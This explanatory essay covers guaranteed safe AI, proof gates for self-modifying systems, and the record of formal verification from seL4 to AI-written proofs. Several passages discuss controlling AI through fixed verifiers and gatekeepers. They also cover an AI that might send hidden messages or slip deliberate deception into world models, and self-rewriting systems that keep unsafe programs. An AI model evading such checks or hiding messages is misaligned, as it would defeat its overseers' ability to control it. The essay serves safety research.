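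The experimenters then gave the systems new tests that revealed the fault. Whether this helped depended on how the system used its archive. In 48 further series, run with parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, ranking programs by their old scores kept 22 unsafe programs in use through 100 rounds, even though each of those archives already contained a correct program. When Zhang and colleagues re-scored the archives with the new tests, the systems chose a fully correct program in all 48 cases. However, on separate tests that combined events in new ways, three of the 48 programs were still unsafe after 60 rounds.

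A proof gate would probably have admitted the same shortcut, because the proof would have relied on the premise that permission changes only when the token does. The new rules made that premise false. But a formal proof lists its premises, so engineers who knew that this one had become false could withdraw every certificate that relied on it without waiting for a test to expose the fault.

Zhang and colleagues also found failures that persisted with no change in the rules. Their systems sometimes tested the current program and two proposed replacements and rejected all three. In tests that started from 42 faulty programs, this happened six times with GPT's proposals and eight times with Claude's. If the rule was then to keep the current program, the unsafe program went on running. Going back to the original program restored safety in every case.

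The Gödel machine follows the first of these rules and keeps its present software when it finds no proof, which is harmless only if that software is still safe. Going back to an earlier version can also fail, because a new rule can invalidate that version too. In one experiment, a change made every stored program incorrect, and the only safe course was to stop until an edit passed the new tests. Stopping is usually acceptable for a program that approves requests, but a dam controller that stops during a flood may do as much damage as one that opens the wrong gate.

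## What guaranteed safe AI kept and dropped

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of designs in which an AI system's actions take effect only if separate components show that they are safe enough. The AI system itself can therefore be as opaque as a large neural network. The designs also include backup controllers to take over from systems that cannot safely stop, such as a dam controller. Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme belongs to this family.

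The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, and the safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the formal definition, the AI system is a policy π, which gives a probability for each action after any history of observations and actions. The world model m takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy and model, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For a dam, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability, under any distribution the model allows, that the town floods within a year.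 The permitted range could be anything up to one in a million.

The model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no agreed probability. A forecast may put the chance of rain at 30%, but the chance that an engineer leaves a maintenance gate open may be unknown. The model can include both an open and a closed gate, and the guarantee then has to hold in either case.

### Weaker and stronger versions

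Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No measured guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a panel of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against scientists' models | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
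| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules with learned definitions of some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written rules that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
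| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

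A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, with a precise model of its sensors and a less precise one of the people around it.

Level 5 of the world model suits only rules about a program's own inputs and outputs, such as "never accept a login without the right password". A rule that the town must stay dry depends on the river, so it needs a model of the river.

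### A self-driving car

Dalrymple and colleagues use a self-driving car as one example. Its specification is a ranked set of rules, in which avoiding a collision might outrank staying in lane. The world model covers the road, the weather, the car's other parts and the behaviour of other road users. Neural networks recognise objects and plan the route.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 6 metres from the car's lane, and the world model allows her to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The car can slow by 5 metres per second every second. From 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, it stops in two seconds, which is just long enough for her to reach the lane. At any lower speed, it can stop before she gets there. The verifier can therefore approve any plan that keeps the car below 36 km/h at this point, without predicting what she will do.

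This model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen, along with much that will not. It stops being sound if she steps onto an electric scooter and moves at 8 metres per second. A runtime monitor hands control to a backup system when it detects an event that the model excludes. The backup has fewer rules and makes weaker assumptions about the road. It cannot switch the car off in traffic, so it has to bring the car to a safe place.

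Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, described a way to simplify the proof in a later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier only has to show that the car will remain in a state from which the backup can recover, not that the main controller will drive safely for the whole journey. If the main controller's plan would take the car out of those states two steps from now, the backup takes over at the next step, while it can still recover. The difficult proof then concerns the backup, which can be much simpler than the main controller.

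### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro, who both helped write the framework, had made a more radical proposal eight months before it appeared. *Provably safe systems* (2023) called for an infrastructure in which powerful machines would run only programs that have a proof of safety. The proposal built on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Such code comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated requirement, and the computer checks the proof before running it.

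Tegmark and Omohundro extended the idea to physical devices. Their "provable contracts" are secure chips that check a rule before a device acts. A DNA synthesiser might make only approved sequences, and an AI chip might stop working unless a regulator keeps sending it digital tokens. "Meta-contracts" govern changes to the contracts, for example by requiring a vote. In an online discussion of the proposal, *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro described the aim as "an absolute foundation of trust".

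They wanted a neural network to discover an algorithm and other AI tools to turn it into ordinary code with a proof, since they did not expect to prove much about the network itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the goal as making harm impossible under the laws of physics. His toy example was a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as Python code, and Dafny, a language for verified programs, then proved that the method works for all numbers, not only those in the training data.

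Tegmark and Omohundro argued that this is the only path to controllable AI. They based their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reasoned that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it.

The argument holds for a fully described finite machine, because a proof could cover each of its possible states. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, so a proof may exist and still be far too long to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The theorem also applies to the machine as the axioms describe it, which may differ from the physical machine.

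The 2024 framework by Dalrymple and colleagues is broader and more cautious than the earlier proposal, which Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) treats as one member of the guaranteed safe family. Dalrymple and colleagues accept probability bounds as well as proofs of impossibility, and they recommend using their approach alongside other methods, including ordinary testing.

### The parts side by side

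Most parts of the newer framework have a counterpart in the Gödel machine or in MIRI's suggester and checker.

| Earlier designs | Guaranteed safe AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Environment axioms | World model | People audit it, and a monitor compares it with events |
| Goal or utility function | Safety specification | Sets a limit to respect instead of a quantity to maximise |
| Checker | Verifier | Stays outside the AI system and may certify a probability |
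| Untrusted suggester | Learned model | Need not write its own proofs |
| Null outcome | Backup controller | Steers towards a safe state instead of doing nothing |

The environment axioms and the world model are especially close. Schmidhuber's axioms also allowed for a set of possible probability distributions.

The goal changed most. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. A Gödel machine whose utility depended on flood risk would treat a reduction from one in ten million to one in twenty million as an improvement, and might use a great deal of concrete to achieve it. Both risks would satisfy a specification that allows one in a million.

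These similarities do not prove that guaranteed safe AI came from the earlier work on self-modifying agents. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* credits Eric Drexler's 2023 Open Agency Model with separating specification, problem-solving and solution-checking. It also describes the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961, as arguably the first system with separate components for world-modelling, specification and verification. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple wrote that recognising the similarity of their plans, at the Bletchley summit on AI safety, helped lead to the paper. The paper cites Yudkowsky's early work on Friendly AI and a MIRI paper on AI systems that accept correction, but not Schmidhuber or the work on tiling agents.

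Tegmark and Omohundro trace their proposal to their own earlier talks and papers. Omohundro thanks Yudkowsky, Critch and Kumar for discussions, so people who had worked on the Löbian obstacle had some contact with the project. But the paper cites neither the Gödel machine nor any MIRI paper. Proof-carrying code paired an untrusted producer with a simple checker in the 1990s, well before MIRI did, so the resemblance can be explained without direct influence.

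### What the framework leaves out

A guaranteed safe system does not have to reason about itself, whereas a Gödel machine has axioms about its own software and must prove that changing it is worthwhile. Ammann stresses that the guarantees concern the formal world model, not the inner workings of a large neural network. Ammann adds that the approach does not try to solve the theoretical problems of "agent foundations", the field that includes MIRI's work on tiling.

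The framework also has no endless chain of successors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The same verifier checks both old and new AI systems, and neither has to verify the other. Engineers can reuse the specification and proof methods, which reduces the work needed for each new check.

Guaranteed safe AI also dropped the requirement of optimality. Schmidhuber's target theorem compares a rewrite with everything the machine might find by searching longer, while a safety specification only sets a threshold. For the dam, the verifier has to show that a plan keeps the flood risk below one in a million, but it doesn't have to rule out a better plan. This is usually much easier, but it gives no assurance that the plan is useful, since a controller that never releases water to the farms could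 pass.

Finally, guaranteed safe AI does not require certainty. The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model acted only on proof that an action would achieve the goal. The newer definition also accepts a proved limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate that would approach a correct limit given unlimited computing time. Such an estimate is a much weaker guarantee, because we may not know how far it is from a correct limit when the computation stops.

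### Whether a fixed verifier removes the Löbian obstacle

The parent agent in the dam example got stuck because it had to prove, within its own formal system T, that T's theorems about the successor's actions are true. An AI system doesn't need that step if the verifier is fixed and separate from the AI. When an AI proposes to open gate 2, the verifier checks a proof in T that this is safe, and then the gate opens. The engineers believe that T is sound, so they conclude that the town will stay dry. Their argument does not depend on which AI made the proposal, so it applies equally to every later AI. Tegmark and Omohundro let AI write the code and the proof, but "not the proof-checker".

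The obstacle can still arise if the verifier approves a whole policy in advance instead of checking each action. Suppose the policy is a program that acts on proofs in T. The verifier cannot approve it by the usual argument if it also reasons in T, but it can if it reasons in T+1, which adds the soundness schema for T. One extra level is enough because the verifier never has to approve its own replacement.

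If AI systems replace the verifier with a faster checker that proves nothing new, the replacement can pass Milawa's test, which only compares what the two checkers can prove. A verifier with stronger axioms cannot pass that test, and the old verifier cannot prove in general that the new one's theorems are true. People can still decide to trust the stronger axioms, as they trusted the original ones. If AI systems had to make that decision by proof alone, the Löbian obstacle would return.

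Rewriting the world model causes a different problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act, while building a simpler symbolic version for verification. Suppose such an agent watches traffic for a year, never sees a pedestrian move faster than 2 metres per second, and lowers the limit in its model from 3 to 2. The verifier will now allow the car to pass the woman 6 metres from its lane at just under 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. The car needs almost three seconds to stop from that speed, but she can reach the lane in two if she runs at 3 metres per second, so the car may hit her even though every proof is valid.

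How fast people run is an empirical question that no formal system can settle, so this error is unrelated to Löb's theorem. Still, a verifier could safely accept some changes to the model automatically. If the new model allows everything the old one did and more, any guarantee relative to the new model also holds relative to the old. The danger comes from removing possibilities, so people could reserve those changes for themselves.

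Changes to the specification follow the same pattern. A verifier can prove that a new rule forbids everything the old one did, but whether to relax a rule depends on what people want. Even a stricter rule can do harm, for example by leaving a dam controller with no permitted action during a flood.

A fixed verifier therefore removes the obstacle rather than just postponing it, as long as people decide when to adopt stronger axioms. If AI systems also rewrite the model and the specification, the risk of error can again build up across rewrites, which Yudkowsky had hoped proof would prevent. Ammann wants AI tools to help experts write world models but not take over the task, because if they did, mistakes or deliberate deception could enter the models unnoticed. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want people to write the specifications with AI assistance.

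### Whether an adequate world model is possible

Doubts about the world model predate the framework. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

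Known physics can also cause surprises. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the example of the "rowhammer" attack. A proof based on a computer's circuit diagram may show that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But an attacker can disturb that cell electrically, without writing to it, by rapidly changing the cells on either side. Dalrymple and colleagues know of such attacks and want proofs that extend down to the physics of the hardware, but those proofs would still cover only the effects that somebody had put in the model.

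The most detailed critique is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

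Dickson argues that the most serious threats are much harder to model than a landing. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he writes, scientists would have to simulate years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from a detailed description of the body. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need 1.4 million petabytes.

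Proponents reply that they don't need such a simulation. Omohundro would have a safety board approve a list of harmless DNA sequences and prove only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. Ammann proposes comparing each protein that a virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but those false alarms don't invalidate the guarantee.

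These replies answer the claim that a guarantee requires a complete simulation, but they also narrow the guarantee. With an approved list, the proof covers the machine, while the safety of the sequences depends on the board's judgement. Ammann's test covers viruses that enter cells by themselves, but not harmful DNA that someone inserts into cells with gene-editing tools, which Dickson also mentions.

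Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and useful. The car example shows why. If the pedestrian stands 1 metre from the lane instead of 6, the same proof limits the car to about 6 km/h, just above walking pace, and people on city pavements are often that close to traffic. To drive at a normal speed, the car has to assume that people rarely step out without warning. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a statistical estimate, and it replaces a guarantee that held whatever the pedestrian did.

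Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can check an explicit assumption and watch for signs that it has failed.

They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, which suggests that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a safety model has to cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker needs only one that works and can adjust it along the way.

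### What a wrong model does to the guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is correct, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. In the worst case, a wrong model always leads to disaster. The total risk is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099, or about 1%.

A proof a thousand times stronger, with a limit of one in a billion, would still leave the total risk at about 1%. If a wrong model led to disaster only one time in 100, the total risk would be about one in 10,000, still 100 times the certified limit of one in a million. Better monitoring would help more than a stronger proof. If the monitor and backup prevented nine in ten of the disasters a wrong model would otherwise cause, the worst case would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

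Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should include uncertainty about itself. If the model did so here, the verifier would return about 1% instead of one in a million. That figure would better reflect the uncertainty, but the 1% has to come from evidence or judgement, because no proof can supply it.

They also give a formula for a model that may fail at any step. If the chance of failure is at most ε per step, the system stays within its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so the risk can compound over steps as it does over rewrites. Short deployments help only if engineers use the breaks to find and correct errors in the model. Otherwise, 100 deployments of 100 steps carry the same risk as one of 10,000.

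### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would not determine which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition of harm, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a farm's default outcome is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A dam controller harms the farm if it opens a gate and the flood lowers the farm's outcome to 0.2, when keeping the gate shut would have left it at 0.8.

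The definition depends on the default, which someone has to choose. If the designers set the default at 0.2 because the farm floods every spring, the same flood no longer counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

Dickson considers misinformation even harder. A genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context, and a chatbot's designers cannot know where its answers will end up. Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, where engineers can list the states to avoid without defining harm in general.

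Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates of guaranteed safe AI talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that it is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they explain why it matters. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together make society much safer, for example by protecting infrastructure from hackers. Those applications would be valuable, but they would not control an AI system that people use for open-ended work.

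Ammann proposes a way to get narrow answers from a dangerous AI without letting it send hidden messages. The verifier would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey almost ten bits. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, so Ammann would permit a small number of extra bits.

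### Neural networks and physical machines

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) is a talk that criticises excessive claims about formal verification but not the method itself. It raises another objection, that nobody can feasibly reason about the billions of numbers in a large neural network. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI does not require such reasoning. In Omohundro's version, a "gatekeeper" stands between the network and the world. The network can compute anything, but it has to supply a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper checks only the proof.

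This works well when the gatekeeper can read the problem directly, as with software. In the car, however, a neural network also decides whether the shape by the road is a pedestrian. Engineers can write the rule "do not hit anyone" without defining what a person looks like in a camera image, but the proof still needs a limit on how often the network fails to detect a person. That limit usually comes from testing, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the tests.

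Dickson also expects AI to help too late. He accepts that it will get better at proving theorems, but thinks that building the necessary models and specifications may require superintelligence, and by then the danger would already have arrived. Ammann points to AI systems that already write simple world models as code, and expects them to become useful assistants well before superintelligence. AI has since become far better at formal proof, as Dickson accepted it would. The disagreement was over building models and specifications, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described world models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct".

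Even a correct proof is useful only if it describes the machine in use. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that its circuits match the proof and contain no secret backdoor, and concludes that such guarantees would require continual physical inspections. The proponents would use cryptographic signatures to link each proof to a particular device, and chips that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. A signature identifies the device the manufacturer certified, but someone still has to inspect the factory to check that it built the device correctly.

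Some of Dickson's criticism applies more to the 2023 proposal than to the later framework. He writes that advocates mostly expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe correctly replied that the 2024 framework allows the specification itself to include probabilities of harm. This makes the framework easier to defend than Tegmark and Omohundro's promise that harm would be provably impossible. But a probability bound still depends on the world model, so the reply does not answer Dickson's main objection.

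## What formal verification has achieved on real systems

Chips and programs are easier to model than rivers or viruses because they follow rules that are already written down. Engineers have proved theorems about them for decades, so we have a record of how much work the proofs took and what they missed.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that manages memory and decides what every other program may do. The developers of the seL4 kernel finished proving its C code correct in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, their research group, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line covered. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

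The theorem compares the code with a more abstract specification of what the kernel should do:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

Suppose the specification lets a program write to a block of memory only if it holds a permission for that block. If a rare sequence of requests let a program write without one, the code would have a behaviour that the specification does not allow, and the theorem would be false. Engineers can also prove properties of the specification alone, such as that one program cannot alter another's data, and the code then has those properties too.

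According to Lin, 80% of the effort of matching the code to its specification went into invariants, which are statements that remain true after every request. One invariant is that references between objects are symmetric, so if A refers to B, then B refers to A. Testing and early use had found 16 faults in the C code, and the proof found another 144.

The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the binary, the machine code that runs. seL4's website describes this as a massive reduction in the assumptions. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the kernel also withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter, in HACMS, a US military research programme.

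### A compiler and a processor

Among other things, seL4's developers first had to assume that their C compiler was correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France developed CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that if a source program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert translates it, the result behaves only in ways the source allows. By 2009 the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. In one step, an unverified routine decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers, and a verified routine checks the assignment. MIRI's suggester and checker divide the work in the same way.

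In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found faults in the other compilers' optimising stages, which sometimes produced wrong code. After about six years of processor time, they had found none in CompCert's verified stages, but they did find faults elsewhere in CompCert. Some were in the part that reads C, which Leroy's team had not yet verified. Another arose because the proof relied on a model of the PowerPC processor that omitted a 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. The limit allows nothing below −32,768, but CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432.

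Intel used formal proof to verify the execution cluster of its Core i7 processor, the part that calculates the results of instructions. Two 64-bit inputs have 2^128 possible combinations, far too many to test. The engineers simulated the circuit with symbols in place of zeros and ones, so a single run could cover many combinations. They then compared the results with a reference description of each instruction. The project took about twenty person-years, and Intel dropped its usual coverage-driven testing of the cluster. The proof assumed that the reference descriptions were right and that the rest of the chip sent the cluster only the signals the engineers expected.

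In 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown, an attack that got around the assumptions of both the Intel and the seL4 proofs. An affected Intel chip could briefly use secret data before it finished checking whether the program was allowed to read it. The chip then correctly discarded the result, but the data had already affected which items were in the cache, and a program could recover the data by timing its own memory accesses. Both theorems were still true, because Intel's proof covered the results of instructions but not their effects on the cache, and seL4's specification did not describe timing. seL4's developers had to add a defence for the affected chips.

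### Verified proof checkers

A proof checker is also a program, so its makers can try to prove it correct. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that they can't use the checker's own logic to prove that it accepts only true statements.

In 2006, John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, worked around the limit with two proofs. He first used HOL Light to prove that its logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. He then added an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets, and proved that the full original logic is consistent. Each proof uses a stronger logic than the one it proves consistent, as in the countdown from T+n.

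Candle, a verified version of HOL Light from 2022, extends the guarantee to machine code. Its developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem the running program produces is valid in its logic. Because HOL4's logic is about as strong as Candle's, they had to assume that a suitable universe of sets exists, which they could not prove in HOL4. Milawa, the prover that can replace its own checker, has a similar guarantee that relies less on such assumptions, because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's.

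Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The CakeML compiler is written in CakeML, and its developers ran it on its own source code inside HOL4. This produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that the machine code does what the source requires. HOL4, a separate system, checks the whole proof, so the proof does not have to assume that the compiler is correct.

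### How AI has changed the cost of proof

seL4's developers once put the cost of verified, high-assurance software at $200 to $400 a line. At that rate a program of a million lines would cost at least $200 million, so few organisations tried.

Language models began to change this in 2025. That September, Tegmark and others published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which a model had to write a program and a proof. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic prover completes much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of it.

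A year later, AI systems were writing very long proofs in Lean. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task people had expected to take years. The seL4 project produced about 8,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof would have taken about 1,600 person-years. Line counts exaggerate the gain, since a machine may use many lines where an expert would use one, but the difference is too large for this to be the only explanation.

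The largest result for software comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with a company called Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that all of them came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if they crash.

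Claude based its specifications on these fuzzing tests. Each test already contains code that passes an input to the library, so Claude only had to replace "these inputs did not cause a crash" with "no input causes a crash". The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input of up to 64 megabytes, and that the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

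In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) verified security guarantees of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One guarantee is forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after a break-in. An AI agent wrote the specification under human guidance, and other agents searched for proofs by themselves. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's small, trusted checker confirmed it against the approved specification.

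The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal, although *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as over three million. The theorems apply to unmodified library code, but not to all of it. The researchers verified a small program that uses the library for one-to-one sessions and messages (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

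### From finding proofs to writing specifications

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so a reader can check that Claude proved the right theorem without reading any of the proof's 13 million lines. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, more than three times the length of the C code that seL4's developers verified. If one of those lines is wrong, the agents may have proved something other than what Signal's users need. The processor rules can be reused in proofs about other programs, so checking them helps those proofs too.

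Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specification and modelling. In their example, an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit, which produced 16 sets of corrections. The faults were real, but finding them did not establish that the rest of the code was correct. For example, an AI might model a bank balance as a whole number of any size when the real program stores it in 32 bits. The AI could then prove that deposits never reduce the balance, even though in the real program a deposit that takes the balance past 4,294,967,295 may wrap it round to near zero.

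Proofs about binaries avoid this mistake because they start from the instructions that the processor executes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86, the processor family found in most desktop computers. The method also removes the need to trust a compiler, but it doesn't help determine what the program should do. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would never crash, so it would pass the test that Claude applied to the 123 libraries. To exclude it, someone has to specify the correct output. Claude proved this stronger kind of property for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, for which a published standard already defines the data format.

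Writing a formal model can be valuable in itself. In *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, Dahlgren (2026) describes how, over six months, AI agents built analysis tools and a Lean model for Miden, a virtual machine that lets people prove they ran a program correctly. The work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. The tools also exposed an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds.

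Finding a proof is therefore no longer the main obstacle to verifying a clearly stated property of ordinary code, though it may still be for very large programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets, but predicts that even those will take considerable resources to verify. Ammann also doubts that a direct proof will always be feasible for complex software that does many things at once, or for a neural network that controls a power grid.

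### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist of units that output either the number they receive or zero. If we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations of zero and non-zero outputs, or about 2 × 10^90. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of 300-unit networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

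Newer tools calculate limits on what each layer can output, so they don't have to examine most patterns separately. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers set during training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many.

The theorems about image classifiers are also narrow. A typical one is that no tiny change to the pixels of a particular photograph will change the label the network gives it. That doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a photograph it has never seen. Nobody has a formal definition of the images that show a pedestrian, so a faster proof search could not prove that the network labels them correctly.

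For networks that control machinery, Ammann places more hope in certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. Let x be the height of a reservoir above its target level, and let V(x) = x². Suppose a verifier shows that, from any level in the permitted range, the controller's next action reduces x by at least 20%. Then each step satisfies

V(next) ≤ 0.64 × V(now),

and after ten steps the excess is at most 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what it was. The verifier has to check only one step from each level, not every possible future. For a more complicated system, engineers can train a second neural network to find a suitable V. The guarantee still depends on the model of how much water flows in.

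### Proof for a program that keeps changing

Of these systems, only Milawa checks its own replacement, but the seL4 theorem suggests how a proof gate for rewrites could work. The gate would accept any new kernel whose behaviours all lie within the existing specification. Every version would have to meet that same specification, and Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle if the checker stayed fixed. An AI system could keep making the kernel faster under this rule for as long as it found improvements.

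Proofs that take less work make such a gate more practical, because every rewrite needs a new or repaired proof. They also mean that Kumar and Fallenstein's toy robot might now take less than the four person-years they estimated in 2017. However, the robot needed proofs inside a second copy of the logic, and none of the 2026 projects attempted those.

The gate could not approve a kernel with a new feature until someone changed the specification. It would show that a new kernel does nothing the old specification forbids, but not that the new kernel is better. None of the proofs about kernels, compilers and messaging software resembles a Gödel machine's target theorem. They are evidence that proof works when requirements are stable and people know the machine's rules exactly.

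Most of a modern AI agent's abilities come from its trained network, which these methods do not verify. A verified kernel could still confine such an agent. If the kernel denies the agent write access to certain files, the agent cannot alter them, however it rewrites itself, provided the hardware works as modelled and the permissions are set correctly.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Containing AI agents is now one of the aims of Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the programme in 2024 with a budget of £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

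The plan had three parts. The first was to create languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which were together meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages. A further funding call for software teams offered £14.2 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The second part was to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would train AI to use these tools. The third was to test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) counts nine research teams in this part.

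ARIA cancelled the second part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed for its main phase, and redirected the £18 million to the tools. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon supply most of the abilities the money was meant to pay for, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants.

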